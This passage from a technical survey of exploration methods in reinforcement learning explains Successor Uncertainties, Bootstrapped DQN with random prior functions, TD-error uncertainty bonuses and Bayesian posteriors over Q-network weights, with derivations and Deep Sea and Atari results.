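| AlphaZero, RND | 10,539 (94% of 35) | 22,801 (91% of 35) |
| MuZero, exact visit counts | 14,339 (100% of 23) | 29,945 (57% of 21) |
| MuZero trained to predict states, RND | 15,241 (95% of 20) | 22,497 (85% of 20) |

Ordinary AlphaZero and MuZero agents never reached the goal in 20 seeds each. The averages leave out failed seeds, which makes the agents that failed most often look better than they were. Results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of about 9,000 steps for the fastest agent. Even so, searching with uncertainty reduced the number of steps by a third to a half in all three comparisons.

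Maps of the estimates during training suggest why. A single UBE prediction was often low for states that led to unexplored parts of the grid, while the search, which combines many predictions, produced high uncertainty estimates for these states more consistently. For MuZero with exact counts, though, the researchers used a copy of the true environment to follow each planned path and look up how often the agent had visited the real states. That comparison shows what search can do with a reliable novelty measure, which MuZero would not normally have.

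Janz and colleagues (2019) argued that the UBE is insufficient for deep exploration by Thompson sampling, even when its variances are correct. Oren and colleagues reply that this objection does not apply to optimistic agents like theirs.

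## Successor Uncertainties: why a variance for each action is not enough

To explore by Thompson sampling, an agent has to draw a whole Q-function, with a value for every state and action. A variance for each action does not determine how those values vary together. *Successor Uncertainties* (Janz, Hron et al., 2019) shows that an agent that draws each value separately may explore no better than one that chooses actions at random, even if every variance is exactly right.

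Janz and colleagues use posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) as their standard of comparison. In PSRL, the agent samples one plausible environment per episode and follows the best policy for it. This works well in small problems, but solving a new environment every episode takes a lot of computation. Drawing a Q-function directly from a belief about Q-values takes less, but raises the question of which properties that belief needs. The UBE aims to match the mean and variance that PSRL's belief would imply for each Q-value. Janz and colleagues call this property propagation of uncertainty, and argue that it is neither sufficient nor necessary for Thompson sampling.

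### The binary tree

The test problem is a tree of $L$ steps. In each state the agent has two actions, one that moves it up and one that moves it down, and which is which varies at random from state to state. Moving down ends the episode with no reward. Moving up leads to the next state, and the $L$-th move up earns a reward of 1. Until the agent first earns that reward it sees only zeros, so it has no reason to expect more from one action than from the other.

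Proposition 1 of the paper applies when, under the agent's belief, the values of different states and actions are independent, each value has a symmetric distribution, and the distributions for all actions in a state have the same centre $c_s$. The agent then carries out any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$ per episode.

The proof is short. Take one action in one state and consider two events, that its drawn value is the highest in that state and that it is the lowest. Reflecting all the drawn values about $c_s$ turns one event into the other. By symmetry and independence, the reflected draw is as likely as the original, so the two events have equal probability. They cannot both happen, so neither has a probability above one half. Because draws in different states are independent, the probabilities multiply:

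$$P(a_1,\dots,a_L)\leq\prod_{h=1}^{L}P\big(a_h\text{ has the highest draw in }s_h\big)\leq 2^{-L}$$

This argument does not depend on the variances. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for the value of going down and 10 for the value of going up. The difference between the two draws is normal with mean zero, so going up has the higher draw exactly half the time. Its large variance makes going up look very good in half of the draws and very bad in the other half.

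The UBE agent meets these conditions, because *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* approximates the belief by a normal distribution with no correlation between Q-values. The agent also draws new noise at every step. Keeping one draw for the whole episode would not help in this tree, because the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode.

A variance for each action does not show how uncertainty about one action is related to uncertainty about another. The same gap appears with two coins, one fair and the other with either two heads or two tails, nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of heads on a single toss, but the chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024 for the fair coin and 1 in 2 for the other. *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark for neural networks' joint predictions, uses a similar pair of coins, and *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband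 and colleagues, 2021) proves that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions. To climb the tree, an agent needs its choices to be correlated, as tosses of the second coin are.

An agent can get around Proposition 1 by starting every Q-value above the highest possible return. Trying an action then lowers its mean, so the centres are no longer equal and untried actions stand out. This can work in a table, but in a neural network, lowering one estimate may also lower those of actions the agent has never tried. Janz and colleagues note that the effect of the high starting values can disappear quickly during training. In *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025) sample tabular Q-values from normal beliefs and prove that regret grows only polynomially with episode length. Their algorithm must therefore violate at least one condition of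 Proposition 1 on a deep tree.

### Why correct variances are not necessary either

A Thompson-sampling agent uses each Q-function it draws only to find the highest-valued action in each state, which gives it a greedy policy. Two beliefs that imply the same distribution over greedy policies therefore lead to the same exploration. For example, if the agent multiplies every Q-function it draws by ten, the standard deviations become ten times as large, but the agent behaves the same way because the ranking of actions in each draw is unchanged. Proposition 2 is the general result that, for any belief with some value uncertainty, there is another that leads to the same exploration but has the wrong variances.

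The published proof is longer and uses separate noise for each state. This reproduces how often the agent chooses each action in each state, but not the joint distribution of its choices across states, which the tree example depends on. Rescaling the whole draw preserves both and is enough to prove the proposition.

Neither result counts against optimism, because an optimistic agent needs only the mean and standard deviation of each action's value. Janz and colleagues call propagation of uncertainty desirable for such agents. Suppose the two actions have equal means in every state of the tree, but going up has a standard deviation of 0.5 and going down has one of 0.1. An optimistic agent then goes up every time. In the Deep Sea experiments of Luis and colleagues, all three optimistic agents learned faster than PSRL, even though PSRL's draws have the right correlations. Learning speed was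 measured by the first episode by which an agent had found the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far.

Random exploration can also work with a separate size of uncertainty for each action, provided that the agent does not draw the noise separately. Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Optimal Randomized Exploration for Tabular Markov Decision Processes*, draw a single number $z$ from a standard normal distribution for the whole episode and then plan backwards from the end:

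$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde V_{h+1}(s')+\sigma_h(s,a)\,z$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are estimates from the data, and $\tilde V_{h+1}$ is the highest Q-value in the next state, clipped to fixed limits. The scale $\sigma_h$ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the visit count. The agent is optimistic everywhere when $z$ is positive and pessimistic everywhere when $z$ is negative. If going up is the less familiar action in every state of the tree, the agent goes all the way up whenever $z$ is positive, which happens in half of its episodes.

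With separate noise at each step, optimism in one place cancels pessimism in another, so earlier methods needed larger noise to explore enough. For $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ steps in total, Xiong and colleagues prove a regret bound that, ignoring logarithmic factors, is of order $H\sqrt{SAT}$, the best any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. The best earlier bound for randomised exploration was of order $H^2S\sqrt{AT}$.

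Independent noise can be harmless if it is added before the Q-values are computed. *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019) proves that a tabular agent can explore efficiently by adding random noise to its training data and then planning with the noisy data. Planning passes the noise in one reward on to every Q-value that depends on that reward, so the Q-values end up correlated.

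### Successor features

Successor Uncertainties, a method by Janz and colleagues, applies the same principle to neural networks by drawing random rewards and computing all Q-values from them. It represents each state-action pair by a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$ and assumes that the expected reward is $\phi(s,a)^\top w$ for some unknown weights $w$. In a small problem, $\phi$ can have one entry for every state-action pair, equal to 1 for the current pair and 0 for the others, so $w$ is a list of mean rewards.

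Putting this into the definition of the Q-function separates the rewards from the path the policy takes:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w,\qquad \psi^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\phi(s',a')+\gamma^2\phi(s'',a'')+\cdots\big]$$

The vector $\psi^\pi$ contains the successor features. When it has one entry per state-action pair, each entry is the expected discounted number of times the policy will take that action in that state. Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation, $\psi^\pi(s,a)=\phi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\psi^\pi(s',a')]$, so an agent can learn them by TD, using the feature vector in place of the reward.

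The uncertainty comes from $w$, which the agent estimates by Bayesian linear regression. It begins with a normal belief that has mean zero and variance $\lambda$ for each weight, and assumes that observed rewards have noise of variance $\eta$. After it has seen features $\phi_1,\phi_2,\dots$ and their rewards, its belief is normal with some mean $\mu_w$ and covariance

$$\Sigma_w=\Big(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I+\tfrac{1}{\eta}\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

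Every Q-value is a weighted sum of the same uncertain weights. Stacking the successor features of all states and actions as the rows of a matrix $\Psi$ gives a joint normal distribution over the whole Q-function:

$$Q\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\Psi\mu_w,\;\Psi\Sigma_w\Psi^\top\big),\qquad \mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a),Q(s',a')\big)=\psi(s,a)^\top\Sigma_w\,\psi(s',a')$$

At the start of each episode, the agent draws one weight vector $\tilde w$, and in every state it takes the action with the highest $\psi(s,a)^\top\tilde w$. It therefore never has to write out the large covariance matrix.

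The tree with $L=2$ shows how one draw can make a whole sequence attractive. Call its two states $s_1$ and $s_2$, ignore the discount, and compute successor features for a policy that picks each button half the time. Suppose the agent has tried everything except going up in $s_2$, and knows that all the other rewards are zero. One unknown reward $u$ remains, and the agent's belief about it is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Then

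$$Q(s_1,\text{up})=\tfrac12u,\qquad Q(s_2,\text{up})=u,\qquad Q(s_1,\text{down})=Q(s_2,\text{down})=0$$

If the agent draws $u=0.8$, going up is worth 0.4 in $s_1$ and 0.8 in $s_2$, so it goes up twice. If it draws $-0.8$, it goes down at once. It therefore completes the sequence in half of its episodes. An agent with the same standard deviations, 0.5 and 1, but independent draws would complete it in a quarter of them. In a tree of depth $L$ where only the last reward is unknown, the chance is still one half with a shared draw, but $2^{-L}$ with independent draws.

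The correlation depends on what the agent has already tried. If the three familiar rewards each keep a variance of 0.01, the chance of going up twice is about 45%. If all four rewards are equally uncertain, it falls to 25%, the same as choosing actions at random. The agent's draws favour going up in both states together only after it has learned that going down gives no reward.

Janz and colleagues prove a related result for trees of any size, assuming that the agent has so far explored at random and has learned the successor features of the random policy exactly. If the agent's draw favours going up in all states before a given one, it favours going up there too with a probability above one half, unless the past data happen to be unfavourable. The chance of such data is at most 21% after 10 visits to the state and at most about 0.02% after 50. The proof does not show how far above one half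 the probability is, so it does not limit how long the agent needs to solve the tree.

### Tests on trees, grids and Atari games

The researchers compared four methods on the tree over five seeds, with up to 5,000 episodes each. UBE did no better than random exploration, as Proposition 1 predicts. Neither did Bayesian deep Q-networks (BDQN), which fit a separate Bayesian linear model for each action on a network's features. Successor Uncertainties solved large trees. Bootstrapped DQN, an ensemble of Q-networks, did too, but it needed about 25 times as much computation to come close to the performance of Successor Uncertainties.

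BDQN had done well in earlier papers on problems that look like the tree. In many of those problems, the same button meant "up" in every state. Janz and colleagues prove that an agent can then succeed while ignoring the state, because a single draw that favours one button favours it everywhere. With one hidden neuron, BDQN would solve such a tree of any depth in a median of one episode. Tests of deep exploration therefore need to vary what the buttons mean from state to state, as this tree and Deep Sea do.

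On Deep Sea, the learning time of Successor Uncertainties grew roughly as $L^{2.5}$ with grid size $L$, compared with $L^3$ for Bootstrapped DQN with prior functions. The $L^3$ figure came from the 2018 paper by Osband and colleagues rather than a new run. Memory limits restricted Successor Uncertainties to grids of at most 160 rows.

For Atari games, one network learns both the features and the successor features, 64 of each per action. Its training loss combines the errors in predicted rewards, successor features and Q-values. The network's output weights supply the mean Q-values, and the Bayesian regression supplies only the uncertainty. Because the features keep changing, old observations gradually lose their influence on $\Sigma_w$. The agents trained on 200 million frames in each of 49 games, with three seeds. The table gives scores as percentages of a human player's.

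| Agent | Lower quartile | Median | Share of games above human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor Uncertainties | 106 | 209 | 78% |
| Bootstrapped DQN | 76 | 160 | 67% |
| UBE | 38 | 107 | 51% |
| DQN | 50 | 100 | 49% |

Successor Uncertainties beat Bootstrapped DQN on 36 of the 49 games and UBE on 43. These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2019 they were weak evidence about correlation. The comparison scores came from earlier publications. The Bootstrapped DQN scores were for its original version, which had no prior functions, and the *Atlantis* score for UBE matches its one-step version rather than the stronger $n$-step one. Many Atari games also need little deep exploration. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which needs a lot, Successor Uncertainties scored 0, against 499 for UBE and 100 for Bootstrapped DQN. On *Venture*, where rewards are also rare, it scored 1,422,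 while Bootstrapped DQN scored 213 and UBE about zero.

### When the transitions are uncertain too

Janz and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the observed transition frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, and so may underestimate value uncertainty. Suppose an action opens a door with some unknown probability, the reward behind the door is known to be 1, and the agent has tried the action once without success. The observed frequency of success is zero, so with exact successor features the method gives the action a value of zero with no uncertainty. An agent that began with a uniform belief about the probability would now have a mean of one third and a standard deviation of 0.24, and would have reason to try again. The successor features also describe a single policy, the average of the greedy policies the agent might draw, although the agent follows whichever policy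 it draws.

Some later methods model uncertainty about where actions lead. Xiong and colleagues' tabular algorithm allows for unknown transitions. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) presents a model of animal learning that replaces the single estimate of future visits with a probability distribution, including the covariances between the estimate's entries.

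For neural networks, Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, put the uncertainty into the long-term dynamics. Their agent explores without any reward and must later perform well on whatever reward function it receives. It learns forward features $F(s,a,z)$ for where a policy will go and backward features $B(s,a)$ for the places it may reach, so that the product of the two approximates the discounted number of future visits. A reward function $r$ becomes a vector $z=\sum r(s,a)B(s,a)$, and the value of acting for that reward is

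$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top z$$

The networks in an ensemble for $F$ then give different Q-values because they predict that the policy leads to different states. All members share the same $B$, because otherwise two members could rotate their features in opposite ways and appear to differ while predicting the same visits. To collect data, the agent picks the $z$ whose policy has the most uncertain value and follows that policy.

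In simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, this agent needed considerably less data to learn good policies than agents that explored in other ways. It seeks the largest variance instead of drawing a random Q-function, so Proposition 1 does not apply to it. But for any given $z$, it treats the reward as known, whereas Successor Uncertainties treats the transitions as known. An ensemble of Q-networks that learn from different random subsets of the data can reflect uncertainty about both rewards and transitions, because both vary between subsets.

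## Bootstrapped DQN with random priors: an ensemble of value functions

An agent can get a random Q-function whose values vary together by adding noise to its recorded rewards and fitting a value function to them. It follows that function for one episode, then starts again with new noise. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) proposed this procedure, randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI), for value functions that are linear in a fixed set of features. Bootstrapped DQN adapts it to neural networks by training several Q-functions in parallel and following one of them in each episode.

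### Noise in the data instead of the actions

Suppose the agent keeps its Q-values in a table and has taken action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $n$ times. RLSVI works backwards from the end of the episode:

$$\tilde Q_h(s,a)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(r_i+\max_{a'}\tilde Q_{h+1}(s'_i,a')+z_i\Big),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,v)$$

Here $r_i$ and $s'_i$ are the reward and next state from the $i$-th try. The average of $n$ noise terms has variance $v/n$, so the more often an action has been tried, the less its value varies between fits. Because $\tilde Q_h$ depends on $\tilde Q_{h+1}$, the noise also affects the values at every earlier state that leads to a rarely tried action.

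Suppose the agent in the corridor from the first section has now opened the door once and taken each of the three steps 400 times. With $v=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at the door and 0.05 at each step. The fitted value at the entrance has a standard deviation of 0.73, and nearly all of it comes from the noise at the door.

The noise represents all the error in the target, including error from having seen only a few next states. Under RLSVI, the value of an action that has failed once to open a door therefore remains uncertain, whereas Successor Uncertainties would set it to exactly zero.

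In their 2017 paper, Osband and colleagues point out that each $z_i$ has to stay the same for all $h$. With fresh noise at each step, a single fit would be optimistic about an action at some steps and pessimistic about it at others, and the two would partly cancel. They also prove a bound for the tabular version on regret averaged over environments drawn from a prior. The bound implies that the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy grows in proportion to the number of states, while the number of transition probabilities grows with the square of the number of states. The agent can therefore learn a good policy before it has learned how its environment works.

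An agent rarely completes a long detour if it acts at random or chooses each action with a newly drawn value function. Suppose one of ten fitted value functions favours walking right for 20 steps and the other nine favour turning back at every step. An agent that draws one value function per episode completes the walk in a tenth of its episodes, but if it draws a new one at every step, the probability of completing the walk falls to $10^{-20}$.

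In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) compared three agents that used the same kind of ensemble, on chains of states with a small reward near the start and a larger one at the far end. One agent followed a single Q-function for the whole episode, another drew a new one at every step, and the third took the action with the most votes from the ensemble. Over 2,000 episodes and three seeds, only the first agent did well on long chains.

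### Several Q-functions in parallel

Bootstrapped DQN keeps $K$ Q-functions and trains them all continuously rather than refitting a neural network from scratch before every episode, which would take too much computation. At the start of each episode it picks one Q-function at random, and at every step until the episode ends it takes the action with the highest value under that Q-function.

Resampling replaces the added noise. When the agent stores a transition, it draws a random mask $m_k$ for each member, equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Member $k$ trains on the transition only if its mask is 1:

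$$\mathcal{L}_k=m_k\big(y_k-Q_{\theta_k}(s,a)\big)^2,\qquad y_k=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\bar\theta_k}(s',a')$$

Each member has its own target $y_k$. If one member has a high estimate for a distant state, TD learning raises that member's estimates for the states that lead there, and the agent heads for the distant state whenever it picks that member.

In their Atari experiments, Osband and colleagues dropped the bootstrap resampling and trained all ten members on all the data, because the agent did about equally well on *Breakout* at every value of $p$ they tried. The members still differed because of their random starting weights and separate targets. Osband and colleagues suggest that resampling matters less in Atari because the games are deterministic, so repeated observations never conflict.

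Across 49 games, Bootstrapped DQN reached human-level scores about 30% faster than DQN on average, with roughly similar peak performance. On 14 of the games, a normalised measure of the reward collected over the first 20 million frames was 0.35 for DQN and 0.62 for Bootstrapped DQN. But the ten ensemble members shared the layers that process the image, and their ten sets of gradients effectively raised the learning rate of those layers. When the researchers divided these gradients by ten, Bootstrapped DQN scored 0.41. Some of the early gain may therefore come from faster training of the shared layers rather than better exploration.

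### When every reward so far is zero

Resampling cannot produce variety that the data lack. If every reward so far has been zero, every resample contains only zero rewards, and all ensemble members may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never seen.

Osband and colleagues illustrated this in 2018 with eleven data points along a line. The first ten had the value 0 and the last had 5. Networks trained on resampled data disagreed widely to the right of the points, because some resamples included the 5 and others did not. To the left they hardly disagreed, although they had no data there either.

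Their remedy is to give each member a prior function, a random network $p_k$ that never changes, and to train only the other part of the sum:

$$Q_k(s,a)=f_{\theta_k}(s,a)+\kappa\,p_k(s,a)$$

The sum appears in both the prediction and the target, and the scale $\kappa$ sets the strength of the prior. $f_{\theta_k}$ learns to cancel the prior function where the agent has plenty of data, but nothing forces it to do so where there is no data, so the members keep disagreeing there.

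Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, show how this works under TD learning. Substituting the sum into the TD error for a fixed policy and collecting the prior terms gives

$$\big[r-\kappa\big(p_k(s,a)-\gamma p_k(s',a')\big)\big]+\gamma f_{\theta_k}(s',a')-f_{\theta_k}(s,a)$$

The trainable part $f_{\theta_k}$ learns from the real reward plus a random one. The discounted random rewards along a path add up to $-\kappa p_k(s,a)$ because all the later prior terms cancel. If training converges, $f_{\theta_k}$ equals $Q^\pi-\kappa p_k$, and adding $\kappa p_k$ back gives $Q^\pi$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the targets more variable, which can make training harder.

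### Why the recipe is exact in linear regression

For linear regression, a random prior and noisy data give exact samples from the Bayesian posterior. Suppose each observation is $y_i=x_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the prior belief about the weights is $\theta\sim\mathcal{N}(\bar\theta,\lambda I)$. With the inputs $x_i$ as the rows of a matrix $X$, the posterior is normal with

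$$\text{mean}=A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top y+\tfrac1\lambda\bar\theta\Big),\qquad \text{covariance}=A^{-1},\qquad A=\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\tfrac1\lambda I$$

To build one member, draw weights $\tilde\theta$ from the prior and keep them fixed. Add fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every observation, which gives $\tilde y$. Then fit additional weights $w$ by minimising

$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-x_i^\top(\tilde\theta+w)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

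The member's total weights are $\theta_k=\tilde\theta+w$, so the penalty on $w$ is a penalty on the distance between $\theta_k$ and the prior draw. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\theta_k=A^{-1}\Big(\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top\tilde y+\tfrac1\lambda\tilde\theta\Big)$$

$\tilde y$ has mean $y$ and $\tilde\theta$ has mean $\bar\theta$, so $\theta_k$ has the posterior mean. Inside the brackets, the added noise contributes a covariance of $X^\top X/\sigma^2$ and the prior draw contributes $I/\lambda$. These sum to $A$, so the covariance of $\theta_k$ is $A^{-1}AA^{-1}=A^{-1}$, as in the posterior. $\theta_k$ is normal because it is a linear function of normal variables.

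In the simplest case, there is one unknown mean, the prior is $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the noise variance is 1, and the agent has observed zero twice. Each ensemble member estimates the mean as $(\tilde y_1+\tilde y_2+\tilde\theta)/3$, where $\tilde y_1$ and $\tilde y_2$ are the observations with added $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ noise and $\tilde\theta$ is a draw from the prior. This estimate has variance $1/3$, which equals the posterior variance. Resampling the two zeros alone would give a variance of zero.

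The proof does not extend to deep networks, and the deep algorithm resamples data instead of adding noise and omits the penalty on $w$. In linear regression, pulling each member's weights towards a random starting point is equivalent to adding a prior function, but with neural networks, pulling the weights was far less effective. Osband and colleagues suggest that a penalty on the weights has little control over the output of a network with very many weights, while a prior function acts on the output directly.

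### Deep Sea and cart-pole tests

They compared the variants on Deep Sea with grid sizes from 5 to 60, using 20 members, five seeds and up to 500,000 episodes. All the ensembles did much better than an agent that occasionally moved at random, but only the one with prior functions scaled to large grids. The cubic growth in learning time mentioned in the previous section comes from these runs, where doubling the grid size multiplied the time by about eight. No member has to begin with a good policy. When the agent reaches a new state, only one member needs an estimate there that is high enough to make going back worthwhile.

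Dropout, which switches off random units in the network, and NoisyNet, which learns how much noise to add to the weights, need less computation than an ensemble, but both failed on large grids even after tuning. The spread of dropout's estimates does not depend on how much data the agent has, since training on two copies of the same data set gives the same distribution as training on one.

Priors also helped in a problem too large for a table. An agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart. It received a reward only while the pole was upright, balanced and near the centre, and a penalty of 0.1 for moving the cart. Only the ensemble with prior functions earned a positive reward. When the prior scale $\kappa$ was small, the agent learned to stand still, and when it was large, the agent took longer to learn. The scale therefore needs tuning, much like the size of a novelty bonus.

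### How many members are enough

An ensemble of $K$ separate networks takes about $K$ times the memory and training computation of one network. Training the members in parallel on separate machines saves time but not computation. Sharing layers saves much of the computation but makes the members less varied. The 2016 agent, whose ten members shared image-processing layers, took less than 20% longer to run than DQN.

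A rough calculation suggests why a small ensemble can be enough. To try a new action deliberately, the agent needs at least one member that estimates the highest value for that action. If each of $K$ members does so independently with probability one half, the probability that none does is $2^{-K}$, which is 1 in 256 for eight members and about 1 in a million for twenty. On a Deep Sea grid with 50 rows, the agent needs such a member in each of 50 states, so an ensemble of eight would lack one in at least one state in about 18% of runs. Real members are not independent, but their estimates also change during training, so a missing member may appear later.

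In experiments, the first few ensemble members provided most of the benefit. A small ensemble achieved most of the improvement on *Breakout* in 2016, and the gains from larger ensembles levelled off early in the 2018 Deep Sea tests.

More recently, Wahab and colleagues tried ensembles of 1, 2, 8 and 20 members with prior functions on four small problems. Twenty members worked best on Deep Sea and on Mountain Car, where the only reward is at the top of a hill. Eight worked best in River Swim, where an agent must swim against a current to reach the larger of two rewards, and two worked best in Puddle World, a navigation task with more frequent feedback. A single network with one prior function was competitive with the ensemble on every problem except Deep Sea. They tried no more than 20 members, so their results leave open whether a larger ensemble would have helped on the hardest problem.

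They also removed the reward from Deep Sea and counted how many cells each agent visited in 10,000 episodes. An ensemble of twenty members was again the best choice, and it covered every reachable cell on grids of 30 and 35 rows but not on larger ones. This is compatible with the 2018 results, because those tests allowed fifty times as many episodes and finding a chest does not require visiting every cell. Their own method, which trains networks to predict random value functions, covered all the grids with a single such function. They note that epinets, small networks that add uncertainty estimates to an existing network, can match a large ensemble with much less computation.

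### Learning from other members' data

When the ten members of an ensemble take turns acting, each gathers only about a tenth of the data it learns from. The rest comes from the other nine, which may behave differently, so each member has little chance to correct its errors about the actions it would choose itself. In 2017, Osband and colleagues warned that this could make training an ensemble less stable.

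Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, measured the effect on 55 Atari games. They trained ten separate Q-networks with the 2016 algorithm and compared them with a single agent that had the same amount of data and used Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimated values. In most games, the individual networks scored worse than the single agent. Letting them vote on each action at test time often made up the loss. Even in most of the games where the voting ensemble beat the single agent, its members did significantly worse than that agent.

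In those games, the advantage came mainly from voting, which has little to do with exploration. The ensemble also voted in the 2016 evaluations, so those scores may partly reflect voting too.

To test the cause, Lin and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the same batches of data. In each pair, an active agent generated 90% of the data and a passive one generated the other 10%. The passive agent did much worse, although the only difference was which agent had produced most of the data. The gap was about as large as the one between Double DQN and an ensemble member, and the two gaps tended to be large in the same games. Ensemble members outperformed the passive agent even though their data came from more policies, so the wider range of experience was probably useful, but not enough to offset the harm of learning mostly from other agents' data.

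A larger memory of past transitions helped on two simulated robots but made little difference on most of the Atari games tested. Smaller ensembles and more shared layers improved the individual members but made their votes more alike, which reduced the benefit of voting. Training each member to predict the other members' value functions as an extra task was more promising, because it gives the network better features for learning from shared data. This reduced the performance loss on Atari games and simulated robots. Combined with voting or averaging, it outperformed both the single agent and the ordinary ensemble.

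The same problem may distort an uncertainty estimate. Two members can disagree because neither has enough data, or because each has trouble learning from data that the other gathered. Lin and colleagues measured scores rather than how accurately the members' disagreement reflects uncertainty, so the size of this distortion is unknown.

### Disagreement about values or about TD errors

A more basic objection is that uncertainty should not be estimated from a network's value estimates. *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, submitted to ICLR 2021, starts from the requirement that the mean and variance of the Q-values at $(s,a)$ equal those of the expected target. Otherwise, the mean and variance of the Q-values are biased as estimates of value uncertainty. The paper states that some bias is unavoidable if a network's last layer has $n$ weights and more than $n$ state-action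 pairs differ in mean value from the pair that follows.

This claim is too strong if taken literally. Suppose that in the corridor with zero rewards, the value of opening the door is a single random weight, and the features are 1 at the door and 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 at the three steps before it. That weight gives the correct mean and variance in all four places. But the features have to encode the discount exactly, and a network that learns its features from limited data will usually get them somewhat wrong.

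The paper's alternative is to measure how much the members disagree about the TD error of a recorded transition:

$$\delta_k=r+\gamma Q_k(s',\pi(s'))-Q_k(s,a),\qquad \sigma_\delta=\text{standard deviation of }\delta_1,\dots,\delta_K$$

If the mean Q-value is too high by the same amount $b$ at the current and next states, the mean TD error is off by only $(\gamma-1)b$, which is 1% of $b$ in magnitude when $\gamma=0.99$. The agent adds $\beta\sigma_\delta$ to the reward for a second ensemble, which is used for exploration. At the start of each episode, the agent picks a member from either ensemble.

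The subtraction removes most of the value uncertainty along with the bias. Suppose the agent has never opened the door and every member satisfies its own TD equation along the corridor. All the TD errors there are zero, so $\sigma_\delta$ is zero, although the members' values for the entrance still have a standard deviation of 0.73. The new signal is closer to a one-step novelty bonus, except that it responds to errors in the value function rather than to unfamiliar images. The second ensemble has to propagate it back to earlier states, as with any novelty bonus.

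The corridor also suggests the best defence of an ordinary ensemble, which is that each member trains on its own target, so its prediction for the door carries back consistently to the entrance. Janz and colleagues showed that the remaining errors in the variances need not harm Thompson sampling either.

The new signal still performed better in the experiments when the environment was random. With strong priors, Bootstrapped DQN solved the deterministic version of Deep Sea at sizes from 10 to 50. When moves could go wrong with probability $1/N$, its performance fell substantially, and adding the $\sigma_\delta$ bonus restored most of it. Using the spread of the Q-values instead, either as a reward or directly when choosing an action, did not work as well. The results are better evidence for the bonus than for the paper's explanation that the difference is due to bias, because a reward based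 on the spread of Q-values has the same double counting as QU-SAC, and random transitions also make learning harder in other ways. Prior functions were still needed, since without them the agent did not reach full performance even with a large bonus.

On seven Atari games that are hard to explore, the bonus raised the mean human-normalised score by 30% over the baselines, with eight seeds and 20 billion steps per run. An ensemble without the bonus brought only marginal gains, and adding prior functions to the bonus gave no significant improvement. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent scored 5,233 without priors and 2,833 with them, compared with a published score of 10,070 for RND. On *Private Eye*, it scored 40,544 without priors and 61,168 with them, compared with 8,666 for RND. The RND agents trained under different conditions, so the exact margins mean little, but neither the bonus nor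 RND was better on every game.

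## Epistemic Value Estimation and Langevin sampling: a posterior over network weights

An ensemble represents the agent's belief about the Q-function with a handful of networks, each of which needs its own training. The Bayesian alternative trains one network and keeps a probability distribution over its weights $\theta$. It starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ and updates it with the data $\mathcal{D}$ by Bayes' rule:

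$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D})\propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$$

Every setting of the weights gives a complete Q-function, so the spread of $Q_\theta(s,a)$ over weights drawn from this posterior is the value uncertainty. For Thompson sampling, the agent draws one setting and acts on the resulting Q-function for an episode.

### What counts as data

The likelihood $p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observations if the weights $\theta$ are correct. In ordinary regression, the observations are noisy labels. In TD learning, the label is a target that contains the network's own estimate of the next value. The usual choice is to treat the TD errors as normal noise:

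$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta,\bar\theta)\propto\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\big(r+\gamma Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a')-Q_\theta(s,a)\big)^2\Big)$$

This is convenient because the weights that maximise it also minimise the ordinary TD loss, but it is often wrong. *Priors Matter* (2025) points out that TD errors are not random if both the environment and the optimal policy are deterministic.

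The dependence on $\bar\theta$ is a deeper problem. Bayes' rule conditions on observations, and a target is partly a guess. Suppose the agent in the corridor has walked past the entrance 400 times but has never opened the door. With $\sigma=1$ and the targets treated as observations, the posterior for the entrance has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$, when it should be 0.73. All 400 targets rest on the same guess about the door, so the repetition adds no information about what is behind it. A Bayesian method therefore has to let the targets vary too, and it is not obvious what the resulting distribution is a posterior of.

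### Epistemic Value Estimation

Schmitt and colleagues replace the targets with simulated returns. In Epistemic Value Estimation (EVE), the network describes the distribution of the whole return $Z$, which they take to be normal with mean $Q_\theta(s,a)$ and a fixed variance. Real returns would be valid observations for this model, but they are very noisy and come from policies that the agent no longer follows. The agent therefore takes one real reward and draws the rest of the return from its own model:

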